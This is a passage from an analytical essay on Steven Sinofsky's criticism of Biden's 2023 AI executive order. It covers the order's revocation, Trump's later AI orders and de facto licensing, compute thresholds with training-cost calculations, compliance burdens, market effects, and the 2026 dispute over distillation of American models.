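Sinofsky was partly right. Commerce proposed rules for cloud companies with foreign customers in January 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty. In April the health department finalised a binding rule that required hospitals and others receiving federal money to look for discrimination in software that guides patient care. Officials had begun work on that rule before the order, under the 2010 health insurance law, so it is poor evidence of the order's effects. The flood of restrictions did not come in the first year. It is impossible to say whether it would have come in a third or fourth, because the order did not last that long.

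### The revocation

The day after Biden signed the order, Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, a newsletter report broadly friendly to the order, noted that the next president could reverse it. Trump bore out Sinofsky's third objection by doing so on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, when the order had been in force for 448 days.

On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He told officials to review everything they had done under Biden's order, to suspend or rescind anything that hindered American dominance in AI, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

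The duty to report to Commerce lapsed, and the department never finalised the rule that would have made it permanent. Biden's White House AI Council also ended. But other related work survived the revocation. NIST's guidance stayed available. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up inside NIST to test models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and continued testing. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its rules for government AI, but kept the senior AI officers in each agency and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

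This reorganisation mostly affected civil servants. It affected companies little, since they had filed some reports and then did not have to file more. If Biden had imposed licences and developers had built their release schedules around them, a sudden cancellation would have done more of the damage Sinofsky described.

### Executive action after Biden

Trump went on to make heavy use of executive orders. On 11 December 2025 he signed "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which targeted state AI laws. According to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, the order directed the Justice Department, Commerce, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies to take action to pre-empt those laws, or override them with federal authority.

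Congress had just refused to block state AI laws when Trump issued his executive order against them. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July to drop a ban on such laws from a budget bill, and Congress then left a similar provision out of the annual defence bill, a decision that WilmerHale's *White House Issues “One Rule” Executive Order to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) calls bipartisan. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", according to WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. Lawyers agreed that signing the order did not cancel any state law, a point Kelley Drye's *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* makes directly. The order was meant to put pressure on states through lawsuits, threats to funding and new readings of old statutes. Commentators called one of those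 readings untested, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

On Sinofsky's own terms, Trump's order was a worse case than Biden's, because Trump acted after Congress had said no, while Biden acted when Congress was still deciding. In *Youngstown*, it counted against Truman that Congress had earlier considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and had declined.

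On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the basis for Biden's reporting duty, against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, under which the government might force a company to supply its product. He calls that an enormous escalation from the reporting duty, which Republicans had denounced as overreach. He notes that the Supreme Court had recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, because courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous text. The tariffs relied on the same emergency powers law as Biden's cloud rules, so the ruling would have given opponents of his order a useful precedent.

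The biggest step came in June 2026. Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited cybersecurity, and the withdrawal was worldwide, according to Fortune's *The problem with US AI policy* (2026). The models returned on 1 July. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. *License to model* (2026), an alert from the law firm HSF Kramer, treats this as a sign that oversight increasingly runs through existing powers and informal coordination, without a dedicated AI statute.

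"The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", an October 2026 analysis on Lawfare, calls the result licensing in practice. That seems right, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its two best products for nearly three weeks will not treat a request for early access as optional. Biden's reporting rule did not threaten developers with the loss of their products.

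These events are the best evidence for Sinofsky's first objection. Officials were worried about hacking, but the law available to them was about exports. Something similar had happened with encryption in the 1990s. The events also weaken the reassuring reply to Sinofsky that a president acting alone can do little more than demand reports because anything stronger needs Congress. The Institute for Law & AI had listed the export regulations among the powers it considered promising two years earlier.

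Brad Smith, the president of Sinofsky's old employer, Microsoft, wants more law and Sinofsky wants less, but both men would rather have published rules than phone calls from officials. Smith made a similar complaint to Fortune in July 2026: "Without rules, businesses can't plan." He described the American system as regulation without transparent or complete rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* that by October Smith was calling for global regulation, including an emergency brake for AI developers.

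### Did Sinofsky apply the same standard to Trump?

In his 2023 essay, Sinofsky faults Obama, Trump and Biden alike for the cycle of orders and reversals. He continued to speak out about government control once a Republican was in charge, in his distillation essay and the July 2026 podcast. Less than three months after Anthropic's models came back, he published no. 243, "Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…", on Washington's record of abusing the technologies it controls. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, sees a still older pattern, in which states keep their monopoly on force by absorbing each powerful new technology.

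All of that is consistent with what he wrote under Biden about the substance of regulation. The harder test is whether he objects to executive orders when he may like their goal. Trump's December 2025 order is the obvious case, since someone who thinks existing law covers AI has little reason to want new state laws. Sinofsky responded to Biden's order within two days. After Trump's, the next essays in his newsletter were about Somaliland's mobile money and the CES trade show, and none of the numbered essays in the following months was about the order. He had no duty to write about it and may have criticised it elsewhere, so there is too little evidence to tell whether he applied a double standard.

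## Did the order favour large companies?

Sinofsky claims that incumbents, meaning the big technology firms of 2023, shaped the order, and that its burdens would keep newcomers out of the market. He tends to run these claims together, but near the end of his essay he briefly separates them, asking anyone who doubts the first to accept that the order is at least "enormously beneficial to incumbents". The claims need different evidence. Even without lobbying, officials can write a rule that only a large company can afford to follow, and companies sometimes lobby hard for rules that do nothing for them.

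### Who shaped it

Sinofsky writes that incumbents gave their input "through their lobbyists and contacts in the White House", but he doesn't name a company, a meeting or a draft. His only claim about the immigration section is that start-ups did not help to write it, "that is for sure". His "good guess" is that the compute thresholds came from people testifying before Congress, and that they chose numbers that would not affect anything they planned to build.

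Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who admired Sinofsky's essay, tried to identify a motive for AI companies' warnings about the technology in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, published that week. He counted the signatories of a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He found 81 from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic and seven from Microsoft, but none from Apple or Amazon and only two junior employees from Meta. He argued that if regulation protects incumbents, it is notable that the early winners in AI were doing the most to alarm Washington while continuing to build the technology.

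Thompson calls this analysis "ultra-cynical". On his account, OpenAI signed because it was ahead, and Google signed because it was slow to release products and would gain from general caution. The main weakness of this theory is that it fits the leader and the laggard equally well, which makes it hard to refute. Another, more mundane explanation is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employed many people who had worried about AI for years. The signatories also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, who were not selling chatbots.

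Neither Sinofsky nor Thompson shows that a company drafted any part of the order, though there was better evidence of corporate influence than they used. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models, and suggested that computing power was the easiest way to define them. Microsoft proposed licences the same month. Before the order, 15 companies had also voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models and protect the weights. So large companies probably influenced the reporting rule. But the order did not include licensing, which would have protected them from competition far more.

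In December 2023, after Sinofsky's essay, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, had played a key role in drafting the order and had proposed its reporting requirements. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had testified to the Senate that year, so Sinofsky's guess about witnesses may have been more accurate than he realised. RAND does not sell AI models, but it had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI catastrophes and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in Anthropic. Although this links RAND indirectly to an incumbent, its role in the order looks more like the influence of people who feared the technology. Sinofsky complains about them too, calling them "doomsayers" who had "won the ear of the White House".

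### The thresholds

Section 4.2(b) of the order contained three numbers. It applied the reporting duty to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (1 followed by 26 zeros);
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

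Sinofsky treats the order's computing thresholds as limits on what people may build, and compares them to a car regulation that caps horsepower. Thompson thought a company could exceed them only if it was "registered and approved". Both misread the section. The thresholds were provisional triggers for reporting, and the Commerce Department had to update them regularly. Sinofsky quotes the numbers but omits the introductory sentence that establishes this.

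We can check how high the main threshold was with a standard estimate of training compute, 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations. Making the prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

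Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Meta's paper on the model gives the same figure. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. For 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a thirtieth of the threshold.

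DeepSeek's paper assumes that renting a chip costs $2 an hour. At that price, with Nvidia's H100 chips running at about 40% of their theoretical speed, 10^26 operations would cost around $140 million. A start-up that can spend that much on one training run can also afford the cost of reporting it to the Commerce Department. A cluster exactly at the third number, the cluster threshold, would contain roughly 100,000 H100s, about six times as many as Meta used for Llama. It would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, and about a month at 40%.

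These figures count against Sinofsky's guess about motive. If the thresholds were too high to apply to Google or OpenAI, they were also too high to apply to a start-up with a fraction of their computing power. The companies with the largest budgets would cross them first.

The biology threshold is the exception because it is a thousand times lower. On the same assumptions, a developer would reach it after spending about $140,000, which some university laboratories could afford. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up about a year old, used roughly 10^24 operations to train its protein model ESM3 in 2024, ten times the threshold. It had raised more than $100 million and could presumably manage a report, but other biologists would have had no compliance staff. Sinofsky quotes the biology threshold but does not build an argument on it, although it is the best example in the order for his case.

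### How the numbers aged

Like Sinofsky, François Chollet, the engineer who created the Keras software library, thought fixed numbers would soon look silly. In a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Chollet compared caps on a model's computing to caps on the number of transistors in electronics: "It's pointless and it won't age well." He thought reckless uses of AI and monopolistic behaviour by model providers might need regulation, but the technology itself did not.

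The cluster threshold became outdated fastest. By September 2024, less than a year after the order, Elon Musk's xAI, founded only in 2023, had about 100,000 H100s running in Memphis. A threshold set at the size of an extraordinary installation now covered a start-up's first big data centre. Sinofsky could fairly count that as support for his argument, although a duty to report the cluster had not stopped xAI from building it.

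The threshold for models had a different weakness, because computing was becoming a worse guide to what a model could do. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on many benchmarks with less than a tenth of the computing. Distillation adds to the problem, because a developer who trains on the output of another company's model benefits from that company's computing, which doesn't count towards the new model's total. Sinofsky had predicted something like this when he wrote that programmers get around hard limits with "a level of indirection".

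A compute threshold can be useful even if the number soon becomes outdated. Officials can measure computing before anyone has finished or tested a model, and few companies use enough of it to be covered. Regulating only what people do with AI, as Sinofsky and Chollet prefer, could mean watching far more people far more closely, and it would do little about a dangerous model that anyone could download. But if the same amount of computing produces more capable models every year, Commerce could not have used one threshold both to catch dangerous models, which may require lowering it, and to spare small firms, which requires raising it.

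Other governments also adopted computing thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, which would cover Llama 3.1 405B. California used 10^26 in a 2025 law on advanced models and reserved the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That revenue test addresses the complaint about start-ups more directly than anything in Biden's order.

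### The cost of complying

The best estimate of the burden comes from the permanent reporting rule that Commerce proposed in September 2024. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2024), the department believed between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

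Every quarter, a company would have to notify the department of any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds. It would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for models but raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, and left biological models to a separate survey. Officials expected more companies to cross the thresholds as AI developed, though they said future updates might limit the increase.

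One clause deserved Sinofsky's suspicion because it said the department's questions had to cover the topics in the order but "may not be limited to" them. The department could have used it to lengthen a short form. The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as a proposal that November, and Trump revoked the order it was based on two months later.

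Sinofsky bases his own argument about burdens on the list of 29 senior officials with a role in AI policy. He says only the largest companies could deal with 29 departments, or call the deputy chief of staff for policy and have the rules adjusted to suit them. He adds that few new companies can manage even the ordinary requirements for selling software, such as SOC 2 (a security audit that business customers ask for) and federal rules on information security and health records.

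The 29 officials, though, sat on the White House AI Council, and no company had to apply to it. A developer above the threshold reported to one department. Sinofsky's argument about access is stronger, since companies with Washington offices comment on draft guidance and a ten-person firm usually doesn't. He also describes a less obvious advantage for incumbents, which is that a cautious hospital will buy from a supplier it already knows if the government treats AI as specially dangerous. He imagines their sales pitch as "stay with us, we're trusted and legal". Incumbents could have this advantage even if the formal cost of compliance were zero.

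Sinofsky feared most for open-source developers. He thought the order's list of dangerous capabilities would give officials a reason to attack their models and force them to defend themselves in court on free-speech grounds. He expected incumbents to welcome these court fights, which few small developers could afford. But no open model released in 2023 came near the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open model weights.

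The order also included some help for smaller competitors, which Sinofsky does not discuss. Section 5.3 told agencies to use their powers to promote competition in AI, including by addressing concentrated control of key inputs such as chips and data, and by stopping dominant firms from disadvantaging rivals. It encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider new rules for the same purpose. The order also steered small-business funding towards AI, with up to $2 million in prizes for start-up accelerators. It told the National Science Foundation to begin a pilot programme to give researchers computing and data.

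Sinofsky's essay about favouring incumbents should have addressed these provisions, but they were small. Two million dollars is less than 2% of the cost of a training run at the threshold. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated much of the computing in the research pilot, so even the help for outsiders depended partly on incumbents.

### The market after the order

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the American market, as they did when Biden signed the order. The cost of computing is an obvious reason. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump revoked the order, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The cost of 5,000 hours of paperwork is trivial compared with sums like that.

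This does not settle how the order would have affected competition if it had survived. During its 448 days in force, Commerce collected reports through a survey while the permanent rule remained a proposal, and very few models crossed the main threshold. Sinofsky mostly feared burdens that agencies might add later. Investment, chip supply and American export controls were also changing, which makes the order's own effect hard to isolate. California's law may provide a better test, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and is in force. If developers keep stopping just short of that threshold, or start-ups abandon large models as they approach it, Sinofsky's argument will become much stronger.

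He also predicted that the order would hand the next platform to American incumbents and, "far more likely", to new companies in other countries. New foreign competitors did emerge, including Moonshot, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The model topped a coding leaderboard ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Information. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare.

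OpenRouter's figures exclude customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, and Just Security estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. The change is still large, and most of it came after the order was revoked. According to Lawfare, American attempts to deny China technology may have pushed it to build a cheaper, open alternative. Sinofsky might like this explanation because it attributes the change to government restrictions, but he was writing about different restrictions in 2023.

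Willison points out that, under Kimi K3's licence, a business that hosts models for others and has more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially.

### The dispute over distillation

On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, using a platform designed to evade detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned within hours that "open source is not open season on American IP", according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). The next day Sinofsky published no. 241, "Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is". He called the recent arguments for government intervention "short-sighted and technically weak" in the subtitle.

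On the other side, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies using distillation to extract capabilities from American models (Toner 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people using AI to develop biological weapons. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the think tank CNAS, treats the practice as a security threat and part of China's effort to overcome a growing shortage of computing power.

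It is less clear how much of K3's success comes from distillation. The head of Arena, which runs the leaderboard, told The Information that the model challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by learning from American models. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* attributes many of K3's gains to its size and some to distillation from Claude.

Sinofsky's suspicion of regulatory capture has more support here than it had in 2023. Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit commercially from restrictions on rivals that copy them. Nvidia organised an open letter that summer defending open-weight models. According to Masnick and Ho in *distillation*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, OpenAI and Google signed it only after their absence drew attention, and Anthropic did not sign. Defenders of open models also have commercial interests. Nvidia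 sells chips to people who run them, and Sinofsky's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that may build on them.

Distillation is also an ordinary method for improving a model after its initial training. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes it as an industry standard, and proposes calling the deceptive kind "jailbreaking or abuse" so that a crackdown does not hurt American developers more than Chinese ones. War on the Rocks similarly recommends sanctioning laboratories that commit industrial-scale fraud without restricting the technique. A ban on distillation would most hurt small companies that cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, which is the kind of barrier Sinofsky warned about in 2023.
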